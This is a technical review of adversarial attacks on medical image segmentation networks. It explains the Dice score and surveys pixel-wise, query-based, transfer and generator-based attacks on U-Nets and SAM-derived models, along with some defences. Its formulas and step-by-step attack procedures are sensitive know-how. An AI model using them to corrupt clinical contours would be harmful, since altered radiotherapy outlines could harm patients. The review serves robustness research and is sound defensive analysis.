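# Generated adversarial images against medical image segmentation networks

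## Segmentation networks, the Dice score and adversarial examples

A segmentation network is a neural network that labels every pixel of an image, for example as liver or background. In a medical scan, these labels outline organs or tumours. Such networks can make serious errors on scans that someone has deliberately altered, even when a person looking at the scan notices nothing odd. The usual attack runs a new search for each image and adjusts all its pixel values together, within a small numerical limit. Fewer studies train a second network, the generator, to produce the altered scan. Chen, Bentley and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning*, were the first to do this for organ segmentation in abdominal CT (computed tomography, which builds X-ray images of slices through the body).

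### What the outlines are for

Radiotherapy depends most directly on segmentation. Before treatment, staff outline the tumour and the organs at risk, which are nearby healthy organs that the beam should spare. Planners then shape the radiation dose around those outlines. This outlining, called contouring, is slow by hand. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* gives times of up to 108 minutes for six organs in the head and neck, and links contouring errors to worse patient outcomes and more damage to healthy organs.

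Software now draws many first-draft contours. *Contouring in transition* surveyed 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries and found that about two thirds use AI contouring in routine practice. In the United States, 68 of the 80 respondents to the *ROECSG report* use AI, mostly for contouring, but that survey recruited through professional meetings and mailing lists, so it probably over-represents AI enthusiasts.

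A member of staff normally checks the draft. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) covers 626 patients from eight radiotherapy departments of the English National Health Service. First reviewers scored 396 sets of AI contours and judged that 15.9% needed no edits, 64.4% minor edits, 16.2% moderate edits and 3.5% major edits. Oncologists did 38% of these first reviews, and dosimetrists, who work out radiation doses, did 43%. To harm a patient through such a system, an attacker would have to make the network produce a wrong outline and then get it past the reviewer.

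Clinics also use outlines to measure tumours. Multiplying the number of tumour pixels by the volume each represents gives the tumour's volume, and comparing scans taken months apart shows whether it has grown. An outline in the wrong place could ruin a radiotherapy plan and still give the right volume, so how much an error matters depends on how the clinic uses the outline.

### How a U-Net labels a scan

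Attacks in this field usually target some version of the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed for biomedical images. *U-Net and its variants for medical image segmentation* (Siddique, Sidike and colleagues, 2020) describes the U-Net as the primary tool for segmentation in medical imaging, used on CT, MRI, X-ray and microscopy images.

A scan enters the network as a grid of brightness values. The first half of the network, the contracting path, applies convolutions, which replace each pixel with a weighted sum of its 3×3 neighbourhood, using the same weights everywhere in the image. After two convolutions, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which halves the width and height of the grid. The network repeats this several times, each time doubling the number of feature maps, the grids that record how strongly a learned pattern is present at each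 place. The final grid is coarse and contains a good deal of context (what kind of tissue lies in a region and what lies around it) but little information about exact position.

The second half, the expanding path, enlarges the grid again step by step. At each step it joins on the feature maps from the matching level of the contracting path, which still contain the fine detail. Engineers call these shortcuts skip connections. A last layer turns the 64 numbers at each pixel into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If $a_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ at pixel $x$, then

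$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{a_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(x)}}$$

A pixel with a score of 2 for liver and 0 for background has a liver probability of 0.88. Giving each pixel its most probable label produces the outline.

Training needs a number that measures how wrong these probabilities are. The U-Net uses cross-entropy,

$$E = -\sum_x w(x)\,\log p_{\ell(x)}(x)$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the label that an expert gave to pixel $x$ and $w(x)$ is an optional weight. (Ronneberger and colleagues used the weights to stress the thin gaps between touching cells.) If the expert marked the pixel above as liver, it adds only 0.13 to the sum; if the expert marked it as background, it adds 2.13. The training program computes the gradient of $E$, that is, how $E$ would respond to a tiny change in each of the network's weights, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

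Expert labels are scarce, and for one task Ronneberger and colleagues had only 30 annotated images. To create more training examples, they drew random displacements on a coarse 3×3 grid, interpolated them to every pixel, and applied the resulting elastic deformation to each image and its labels together. A network trained this way has already been trained on many deformed organs, which is relevant to attacks that deform them deliberately.

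### The Dice score

To test a trained network, researchers compare its outline with a reference outline, usually one that an expert drew. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021), in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, report that the Dice score is by far the most widely used measure for this in medical image analysis. If $P$ is the set of pixels that the network labels as, say, kidney, and $G$ is the set in the reference, then

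$$\text{Dice}(P,G) = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

The Dice score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect agreement), and many papers report it as a percentage. Suppose the reference kidney covers 300 pixels and the network labels 240 pixels as kidney, of which 216 lie inside the reference. The Dice score is 2 × 216 / (240 + 300) = 0.80. It is also the harmonic mean of the share of the network's pixels that are correct (216/240 = 0.90) and the share of the kidney that the network found (216/300 = 0.72).

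The same boundary error lowers the Dice score more for a small structure than for a large one. A 20×20-pixel square shifted sideways by one pixel scores 0.95 against its original position, while a 4×4 square shifted by the same amount scores 0.75. A fall of 0.2 can therefore mean a serious error on a liver but a barely visible one on a small lesion, so comparing attacks across organs by Dice alone is risky.

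The Dice score also doesn't measure whether the reference outline is correct. When an attack changes a scan, the original outline is a valid reference only if it still fits the anatomy shown in the altered image.

### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a classifier (a network that gives one label to a whole image) had labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make the label wrong. They found changes too small to notice for every network they studied. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call these changes small but intentionally worst-case, which distinguishes them from random noise. In the 2013 experiments on handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits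 hardly readable still left a classifier right about half the time, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero. A search can therefore find failures that random disturbance would almost never cause, so the existence of an adversarial example is poor evidence of how often a network fails in ordinary use.

The search usually runs on the same gradients as training. During training the program asks how the error responds to each weight. An attacker holds the weights fixed and asks how the error responds to each pixel. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the error:

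$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x C(f(x), y)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ the correct answer and $C$ the error measure. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, applied the method to a U-Net that outlined livers in CT scans with a Dice score of 0.857 on its test set. The altered scan looked almost the same as the original, but the liver mask was plainly worse.

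What counts as a small change needs a rule. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual ones. Write $\delta_i$ for the change to pixel $i$, with brightness scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

A limit on the L2 distance caps the total change to an image, while a limit on the L-infinity distance caps the change to any one pixel but lets the attacker change them all. The two distances can rank the same pair of attacks in opposite order. Changing every pixel of a 512×512 scan by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of 5.12, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both. Carlini and Wagner state that no such distance perfectly measures what people see as similar. Even so, the definition of an adversarial example still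 requires both a natural-looking input and a small numerical change, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Generated attacks keep the natural look but often limit the numerical change much less strictly.

An attack is targeted when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and untargeted when any wrong answer is enough. A targeted attack on a classifier might change the output from "benign" to "malignant". On a segmentation network, it might remove the left kidney from the output and leave every other outline unchanged.

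Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the target network's weights and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker has access to neither the weights nor the gradients. Mercolli and colleagues think white-box access is unlikely in medicine because vendors of commercial software seldom disclose such details. This secrecy gives only partial protection, since an attacker who can send images to the target network and see its outputs can use them to train a substitute, attack the substitute, and hope that the resulting images also fool the target.

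Adversarial examples can transfer between networks, but their success varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial digits made for one network on others, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair. Those networks were small digit classifiers, very different from a commercial contouring product, and the wide range suggests that transfer to any given product should be measured rather than assumed.

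### Why success comes in degrees

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the predicted label. A segmentation network assigns more than 260,000 labels to a 512×512 slice, and an attack may change forty of them or most of them, so researchers have to decide how much damage counts as success. Chen and colleagues count an attack on an organ as successful once the organ's Dice score has fallen by 30% of its original value, for instance from 0.95 to about 0.66. This threshold is reasonable but arbitrary. A 25% fall would count as a failed attack, although few oncologists would want to treat a patient using the resulting outline. Success rates from studies with different thresholds are not comparable, and the Dice scores before and after an attack are more informative than a success rate.

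Even those scores hide the kind of error. Here are three wrong outlines of the 300-pixel kidney, all with the same Dice score:

| Network's outline | Pixels outlined | Pixels inside the reference | Dice | Error in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | 180 | 180 | 0.75 | −40% |
| Too large | 500 | 300 | 0.75 | +67% |
| Displaced | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0% |

In a radiotherapy plan, the outline that is too small leaves 40% of the kidney unprotected, while the one that is too large might lead planners to hold back dose from tissue that needs it. The displaced outline would still serve someone who only wanted the organ's size. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of expert recommendations on evaluation measures, advises pairing the Dice score with a measure of boundary distance whenever the position of the boundary is of interest, as it always is in radiotherapy.

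### Three kinds of generator

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) describes the variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a latent code, a short list of numbers, by outputting a mean and a spread for each number, from which the program draws the code at random. The decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty that grows as the codes drift away from a standard bell curve. Because of this penalty, a new code drawn from the bell curve usually decodes into a plausible new image. Chen and colleagues found this design fairly simple to train but its images blurry, which they attributed to the squared-error loss.

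A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other. ("Adversarial" here refers to that contest, not to attacks.) *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the original version, in which a generator turns random numbers into an image and a discriminator outputs the probability that a given image is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's guesses and adjusting the generator to make them worse. In theory, the contest ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator can do no better than output one half for every image. In practice, training is unstable. If the discriminator separates real from generated images easily, the generator has almost no gradient to follow. The generator may also "collapse" and produce the same few images repeatedly.

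Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, changed what the discriminator computes. Their version outputs a score with no fixed range, and training pushes the average score of real images as far as possible above that of generated ones:

$$W = \max_{f}\;\Big(\text{average of } f(\text{real}) \;-\; \text{average of } f(\text{generated})\Big)$$

The maximum is over functions $f$ whose score cannot change faster than the image does. Under that restriction, $W$ equals the Wasserstein distance. If the two collections of images were piles of earth, this would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. The generator trains to reduce this distance, which falls smoothly as the collections approach each other, even before they overlap, so the generator has a usable gradient from the start. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the restriction by clipping the discriminator's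 weights to a narrow range, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, soon replaced clipping with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. The 2017 paper also argued that a fully trained discriminator of this kind rules out collapse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, argues more cautiously that controlling the slope often steadies training but doesn't remove collapse or guarantee that the discriminator has found the best $f$.

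A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Training takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, more of it at each step $t$. *Weighted Support Points from Random Measures* (2025) gives the result for any step in one line,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0, so that the last image is practically pure noise. A network sees the noisy image and the step number and learns to predict the noise in it. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, running the network at every step. That makes generation slower than a single pass through a decoder, and in this basic form the starting noise has as many numbers as the image has pixels, so there is no short latent code to adjust. Medical researchers already use such models to edit scans: *Generating 3D Pseudo-Healthy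 Knee MR Images to Support Trochleoplasty Planning* (2024) applies one to produce healthy-looking versions of patients' knees as a guide for surgeons.

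## Experiments with pixel-wise attacks on medical segmentation

Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of medical segmentation networks comes from pixel-wise attacks, which change a scan's pixel values directly and need no generator.

### One gradient step, then many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one adjustment for a segmentation network, which is to compute the error over the labels of all pixels instead of a single label. Each input pixel influences every output label within a certain distance. In one chest X-ray network discussed below, that region is 184 pixels wide, so one input pixel can affect about 34,000 labels. The gradient at that pixel is the sum of these effects, including those with opposite signs, and FGSM keeps only the sign of the sum.

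*Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models* (Wang and Xu, 2024) applied this single-step attack to four U-Net variants that outline the stomach and bowel in MRI. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, about two grey levels in an 8-bit image. The most accurate network's Dice score fell from 0.80 to 0.38, and the other three ended between 0.39 and 0.46.

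The attack's strength depended heavily on the loss used to compute the gradient. When Wang and Xu used the training loss (a mix of Dice loss and focal loss), one network kept a Dice score of 0.62. With plain cross-entropy, its score dropped to 0.39. This is probably because focal loss gives very little weight to pixels that the network already labels correctly and confidently, which are the pixels an attacker most needs to change. A network can therefore look fairly robust just because the attack used the wrong loss.

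Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x C(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The clip function moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit, which is the "projection" in the name. With $\epsilon = 0.04$ and $\alpha = 0.002$, a pixel that moves in the same direction at every step reaches its limit after 20 steps. Further steps still help because the gradient changes with the image and some pixels reverse direction. For a targeted attack, the program replaces the correct labels $y$ with the labels the attacker wants and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

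### Driving pixels to wrong labels

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, designed an attack specifically for networks that label many pixels at once. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) works like this:

1. Assign every pixel $n$ a wrong label $l'_n$ in place of its correct label $l_n$.
2. Run the network and list the pixels that it still labels correctly. This list is the active set.
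3. Add up, over the active set only, the gradients that raise the score of the wrong label and lower the score of the correct one:

$$r = \sum_{n \in \text{active}} \nabla_x \big( z_{n,\,l'_n} - z_{n,\,l_n} \big)$$

4. Rescale $r$ so that its largest value is half a grey level, and add it to the image.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the active set is empty or after 200 rounds.

DAG sets no fixed limit like $\epsilon$ on the total change to an image. The change stays small because each step is small and because the attack stops targeting pixels once the network mislabels them. On photographs, DAG reduced one network's mean intersection over union (IoU) from 65.49% to 4.09%. IoU is the overlap of two regions divided by the area they cover together. It is stricter than the Dice score; for example, a Dice score of 0.80 corresponds to an IoU of 0.67. When Xie and colleagues moved the same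 pixel changes to random positions, the mean IoU was 65.47%, almost the original value. Since the changes were the same size in both tests, their arrangement caused the damage.

Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, used DAG to attack networks that label brain structures in MRI. They had 27 brain volumes and kept about a fifth, only five or six, for testing. Their three networks differed in skip connections: SegNet had none, the U-Net had long ones, and a DenseNet had both long and short ones. The attacks used three kinds of wrong labels. One turned everything into background, one gave a random class to a small share of pixels, and one enlarged a single structure and left the rest unchanged. Paschali and colleagues made the altered scans on separately trained networks, so the attacks were black-box. For comparison, they also added Rician noise, which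 is typical of MRI, and matched it to the attacks on structural similarity (SSIM). SSIM measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images.

| Network | Dice, clean scans | Dice, Rician noise | Dice, average over attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| U-Net | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

The U-Net and the DenseNet performed equally well on clean scans, but the DenseNet scored 0.21 higher under attack. Paschali and colleagues credit its extra connections, which is plausible but hard to establish with three networks and so few brains. They also argue that adversarial changes differ in kind from noise. The DenseNet results support this well, but the SegNet results support it much less, because ordinary noise caused about two thirds as much loss as the attacks did. Scores also varied widely around the averages. The DenseNet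 stayed at about 0.8 under attacks that enlarged one structure but fell as low as 0.415 under attacks that aimed for all background.

### Forcing a chosen outline

Scrambled labels rarely look like anatomy, so a reviewer would probably notice them. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, raised this objection to DAG and built an attack that produces a mask of the attacker's choice. They call it the Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack. If $t_n$ is the label that the attacker wants at pixel $n$ and $\hat{y}_n$ is the network's current label there, each step adds a multiple of

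$$P = \sum_{n:\ \hat{y}_n \neq t_n} \nabla_x\, g_{n,\,t_n}(x)$$

where $g_{n,t_n}$ is the network's output for the wanted label. Only pixels that don't yet match the target mask contribute. In DAG, a pixel drops out as soon as its label is wrong in any way, whereas here it keeps contributing until it has one particular label. As the mask fills in, fewer pixels contribute and the sum weakens, so the program multiplies it by a factor that grows with the overlap reached so far.

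Ozbulak and colleagues attacked two U-Nets, one for skin lesions and one for the optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, which doctors examine for glaucoma). They averaged their results over 1,000 altered images. Each target mask came from another image in the same dataset, so it had a realistic shape. When all pixels contributed at every step, the IoU between the network's output and the target mask was only 47% for optic discs and 43% for lesions. Dropping the finished pixels raised this to 94% and 89%, and the growing factor then raised the optic disc result to 97%. The most altered pixel changed by about 0.17 of the brightness range on average, which isn't tiny. Ozbulak and colleagues describe the changes as mostly invisible, but this is their own judgement.

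The target mask doesn't have to be anatomically possible. In *Adversarial Heart Attack*, Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues (2021) made a U-Net-like network outline the heart in chest X-rays as a playing-card heart symbol. They used PGD with 100 steps on 20 test images. When each pixel could change by up to 2% of the brightness range, the network's output overlapped a small heart symbol with an IoU of 97.8% and a large one with 95.2%, compared with 87.3% for the real heart on unaltered X-rays. A single FGSM step never produced the symbol.

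Bortsova and colleagues also tried to shrink and enlarge each structure. They could enlarge the heart by a factor of 1.8 and still match the target with an IoU of 95.1%, but the left lung reached only 78.3%, because its outline often did not extend into the air beside the body or the region between the lungs. When they shrank a collarbone, the lung outline tended to close in around it, although the target mask had background there. They conclude that the network relied on brightness, texture and which structures usually touch, and had not really learned the shape of a heart. The surroundings also mattered, since the symbol broke up when they confined the pixel changes to a box around the heart.

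All of these attacks required the target network's weights. For a black-box test, Bortsova and colleagues trained a surrogate with the same design, on a training set that shared 77 of its 100 images with the target's. Targeted attacks made on the surrogate never made the target output a heart symbol. Untargeted attacks transferred better, reducing the average IoU over five structures from 90.3% to 74.7% at the 2% limit and to 12.7% at 8%. They infer that the risk of an attacker producing a chosen false outline is limited while the weights stay secret. This is a fair reading of their experiment, though they tried only a basic transfer attack.

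### Thyroid ultrasound: 500 queries and no gradients

An attacker without the weights can also skip the surrogate and query the target network directly. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) tested this on a U-Net, using short ultrasound clips of 192 nodules from 167 patients at one centre. The network was trained on 140 nodules and validated on 21, and the attack targeted the middle frame of the clips of the remaining 31. The attacker could send 500 images per clip and received only the finished mask for each, with no probabilities or gradients.

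Two attacks are based on the physics of ultrasound. The speckle attack imitates the grainy pattern that echoes produce in every ultrasound image. It generates random noise with the statistics of speckle, smooths it, makes it strongest near the edge of the network's current outline, and multiplies the image by it. The frequency attack uses a Fourier transform to split the image into waves of different fineness, randomly shifts the medium-fine waves, which contain much of the tissue texture, and reassembles the image. Each attack runs for 50 rounds, testing ten random variants per round and keeping the one that lowers the Dice score most.

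The speckle attack lowered the mean Dice score from 0.76 to 0.47, and the frequency attack lowered it to 0.65. Losses on individual clips ranged from 0.04 to 0.78 under the speckle attack. The network both missed nodule tissue and labelled healthy tissue as nodule. The two attacks also show that numerical limits are a poor guide to appearance. The largest pixel change averaged about 0.09 for the frequency attack, against 0.27 for the speckle attack, and the frequency attack's L2 distance was also smaller. Yet its images looked less like the originals, with an SSIM of 0.82 against 0.94.

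Dietrich and McShannon compared these results with SimBA, a generic query attack that changes one pixel at a time, and found that SimBA lowered the Dice score only to 0.75. This comparison favors the ultrasound attacks, because with 500 queries SimBA can try fewer than 1% of the pixels in a 256×256 image. At a step size of 0.05, its reported L2 distance of 0.29 corresponds to only about 34 changed pixels.

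They then tested three defences that process the image before or during segmentation without changing the network. The first averages the network's output over five randomly rescaled and blurred copies of the image. The second applies a fixed blur and a median filter to remove fine noise. The third makes five copies with random shifts, noise and other small changes, and gives more weight to outputs that agree with the majority.

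| Mean Dice score | No defence | Random rescaling and blur | Fixed denoising | Weighted vote of five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Speckle attack | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Frequency attack | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Dietrich and McShannon calculate that the defences recovered 28% to 36% of the Dice score lost to speckle. All three gains were statistically significant, but even the best defence left the network far below its normal accuracy. Against the frequency attack, the defences recovered 8% to 21%, and none of the gains was significant. The defended networks found more of the nodule but also labelled more healthy tissue as nodule, and the two effects nearly cancelled. With only 31 images, though, this is weak evidence that the defences do nothing. The confidence interval for random rescaling runs from a loss of 0.03 to a gain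 of 0.07, and a gain of 0.07 would be more than half of the loss caused by the attack.

The paper describes the loss of accuracy from denoising unaltered images as negligible. That is true of the Dice score, but less clearly true of the boundary. With denoising, the average 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are after ignoring the most extreme 5% of distances, rose from 33 to 41 pixels. A few bad cases heavily influence this average, so the rise may not mean much, but it is worth checking when an accurate edge matters.

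These figures would be lower for a realistic attacker, who would seldom have the radiologist's reference outline that the program used to decide which variant did the most damage. Dietrich and McShannon call this set-up "oracle-assisted" and suggest that a real attacker could instead push the output away from the network's own first answer. But the test was too easy on the defences, because Dietrich and McShannon made the altered images once, against the undefended network, and only then switched the defences on. An attacker who queried the defended system would keep only variants that survive the blur. The recovery of 28% to 36% therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or doesn't adapt to it.

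### Segmenters that take prompts

Many newer segmenters need a prompt along with the image. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object a user marks with a point or a box, and researchers have adapted it to medical scans, as in MedSAM. Vision-language segmenters take a written description instead.

Budathoki and Dhakal (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, fine-tuned one of these, CLIPSeg, on three kinds of medical image and attacked it with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD. These are the Dice scores when each pixel could change by 0.03:

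| Images | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel polyps (endoscopy) | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Skin lesions (photographs) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Heart (ultrasound) | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

The heart result is clear, and at a limit of 0.1 the score fell further, to 0.15. The other two rows, for polyps and skin lesions, look wrong. Forty steps should do at least as much damage as one step under the same limit, but here they did less. On polyps, PGD also did less damage at a limit of 0.03 than at 0.01, although every image the tighter limit allows is also allowed under the looser one. The most likely explanation is a badly tuned attack, so the 0.90 for skin lesions is not evidence that the network is robust. Budathoki and Dhakal suggest that colour images resist better because an attack on one colour channel leaves the other two intact. That seems doubtful, since both methods change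 all three channels at once.

Attackers can also exploit SAM's public weights. A company that fine-tunes SAM on private scans can keep the new weights secret, but they will still resemble the public ones. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked a version of SAM that its developers had fine-tuned to outline organs in abdominal CT. They used only the public image encoder and looked for pixel changes of at most 10 grey levels that push the encoder's features as far as possible from those of the original scan. The attacker doesn't need to know which organs the target network outlines.

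A plain version of this attack lowered the mean Dice score from 0.82 to 0.41. Xia and colleagues then added random noise to the gradient at each stage of the encoder, to imitate the unknown effects of fine-tuning, and the score dropped to 0.06. Starting from a precomputed pattern lowered it to 0.05. Bortsova's heart symbols failed to transfer, but that attacker wanted one exact outline and used a network trained separately from the target. Xia and colleagues accepted any wrong outline, and their target was fine-tuned from the network they attacked. Keeping weights secret therefore protects a product much less if it is built on a public model.

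These attacks compute new pixel changes for every scan. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that can be added to any image. Budathoki and Dhakal looked for one that works on medical images and didn't find any. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) had more success on photographs, attacking SAM3, which outlines every instance of a thing the user names. For each candidate outline, SAM3 multiplies a confidence score by the estimated probability that the named thing is in the image. The attack lowers this product so that the object disappears from the output, and it also distorts any outlines that remain. Using 100 training images and a limit of 8 grey levels, Wang and colleagues reduced SAM3's average precision, a combined score for finding and outlining objects, from 59.4 to 18.7 out of 100. Their adaptation of the method in *Vanish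 into Thin Air* (2025), which targets the older SAM2, lowered the score only to 56.8. Other work, such as *Robust SAM* (2025), looks for changes that work whether the user prompts with points or boxes. Whether a universal pattern would work on CT or MRI remains open.

Prompts can also cause errors without any change to the image. *BREPS* (2026) searches for the box prompt that makes a promptable segmenter perform worst. MedSAM's average score over three medical datasets fell from 61.5 out of 100 with a box drawn tightly around the target to 52.4 with the worst box. Users often draw slightly different boxes, so some of this loss could occur without an attacker.

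### Changes that a small limit rules out

A tight limit on pixel changes makes an attack easy to score. The organs stay in place, so the original reference outline is still correct and any fall in the Dice score is due to the network's error. But the limit also excludes most of the ways real scans differ. Suppose a kidney has a brightness of 0.6 and the fat around it 0.4. Moving the kidney sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along its edge by 0.2, five times the limit that Xia and colleagues allowed. A faint shadow that darkens the kidney by 10% changes its pixels by 0.06, which also exceeds the limit. PGD can find an image very close to a given scan on which the network fails badly, but under such a limit it doesn't test how the network handles a slightly larger liver or a different scanner.

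A network's performance under one kind of image change is a poor guide to its performance under another. In the brain MRI experiment of Paschali and colleagues, U-Net handled scanner-like noise far better than SegNet (0.759 against 0.595) but did slightly worse under the DAG attack (0.453 against 0.470). Choosing between them by resistance to DAG would therefore have favored the network that handles noisy scans worse. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) covers 40 kinds of image degradation, 28 of them specific to one imaging method, and finds that these 28 dominate the segmentation failures of MedSAM and a similar model, SAM-Med2D. A search for the most damaging tiny change to each pixel would probably find few of these degradations.

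## What changes when a trained network produces the attack

PGD starts from scratch on every scan, so attacking 1,000 scans with 40 steps each takes 40,000 gradient computations through the target network. Researchers have used trained networks to attack in two ways. Some train a network that takes in an image and outputs a harmful change to it in a single pass, which replaces the step-by-step search. Others take a network that already makes realistic images and search for an attack among the images it can make. Researchers call both networks "generators", but only a network trained to imitate real images gives much reason to expect realistic anatomy.

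### Three optimisation problems

Let $f$ be the target network, whose weights stay fixed, $y$ the correct labels and $C$ the error measure, for instance cross-entropy averaged over all pixels. A pixel-wise search takes one image $x$ and solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; C\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

For a 512×512 scan the program adjusts 262,144 numbers, one per pixel. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) calls this the most common type of attack. Other attacks instead look for the smallest change that does a set amount of damage, such as mislabelling 99% of the pixels.

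Training a generator $G$ to produce the change replaces the single image with an average over many:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[C\big(f(x+G_\theta(x)),\,y\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G_\theta(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ for every } x$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over training images. Training now adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$, and once it has finished, the generator can attack a new image without further optimisation.

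A latent-code search uses a generator $g$ that turns a code $z$ into a complete image. Its weights stay fixed too, and the program adjusts only the code, often a few hundred numbers:

$$\max_{z}\; C\big(f(g(z)),\,y_z\big) - \lambda\,\|z-z_0\|$$

Here $y_z$ is the correct answer for the image $g(z)$, $z_0$ is the starting code and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search is held near $z_0$. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) solved a version of this problem to attack classifiers. It penalised a number in the code only when that number moved more than a set distance from its starting value, and it added a second classifier to check that the image still showed the intended class. No term limits how much any pixel can change.

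| | Search on one image | Generator trained to attack | Search over latent codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program adjusts | Every pixel | The generator's weights | The latent code |
| What keeps the image plausible | The norm limit | The norm limit, sometimes with a discriminator | The realism of the pretrained generator |
| Cost of each new image | Many passes through the target | One pass through the generator | Many passes through both networks |
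| Access to the target | Weights or many queries, for every image | Weights during training only | Weights or many queries, for every image |

### Generative Adversarial Perturbations

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators to attack both classifiers and segmentation networks. They tried two designs. One was a U-Net, the same design that outlines organs, but with a pattern of pixel changes as its output. The other, a ResNet generator, shrinks the image, passes it through a series of blocks that each add a correction to their own input, and enlarges the result. One round of training goes like this:

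1. The generator takes in an image $x$ and outputs a raw pattern $r$.
2. The program multiplies the whole pattern by $\min(1,\ \epsilon/\|r\|)$, so that its norm is at most $\epsilon$.
3. It adds the pattern to the image and clips the sum to the valid brightness range.
4. The target network labels the altered image, and the program computes the fooling loss from those labels.
5. The gradient of that loss passes back through the target, which doesn't change, and updates the generator.

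Step 2 scales the whole pattern to fit the limit, while PGD clips each pixel separately. Suppose the limit is 10 grey levels and the raw pattern changes one pixel by 40 and another by 4. Scaling turns these changes into 10 and 1, while clipping would give 10 and 4. Scaling preserves the relative sizes of the changes, but a single extreme pixel shrinks the changes to all the others.

The fooling loss for an untargeted attack is

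$$l_{\text{fool}} = -\log H\big(k(\hat{x}),\,y\big)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the altered image, $k(\hat{x})$ holds the target's class probabilities and $H$ is the cross-entropy. Training lowers this loss by raising $H$. Because of the logarithm, raising the cross-entropy from 0.1 to 0.2 counts for as much as raising it from 5 to 10, so the generator gains relatively little by making a bad output even worse. For a targeted attack, the loss is $\log H(k(\hat{x}),t)$, where $t$ is the label map that the attacker wants.

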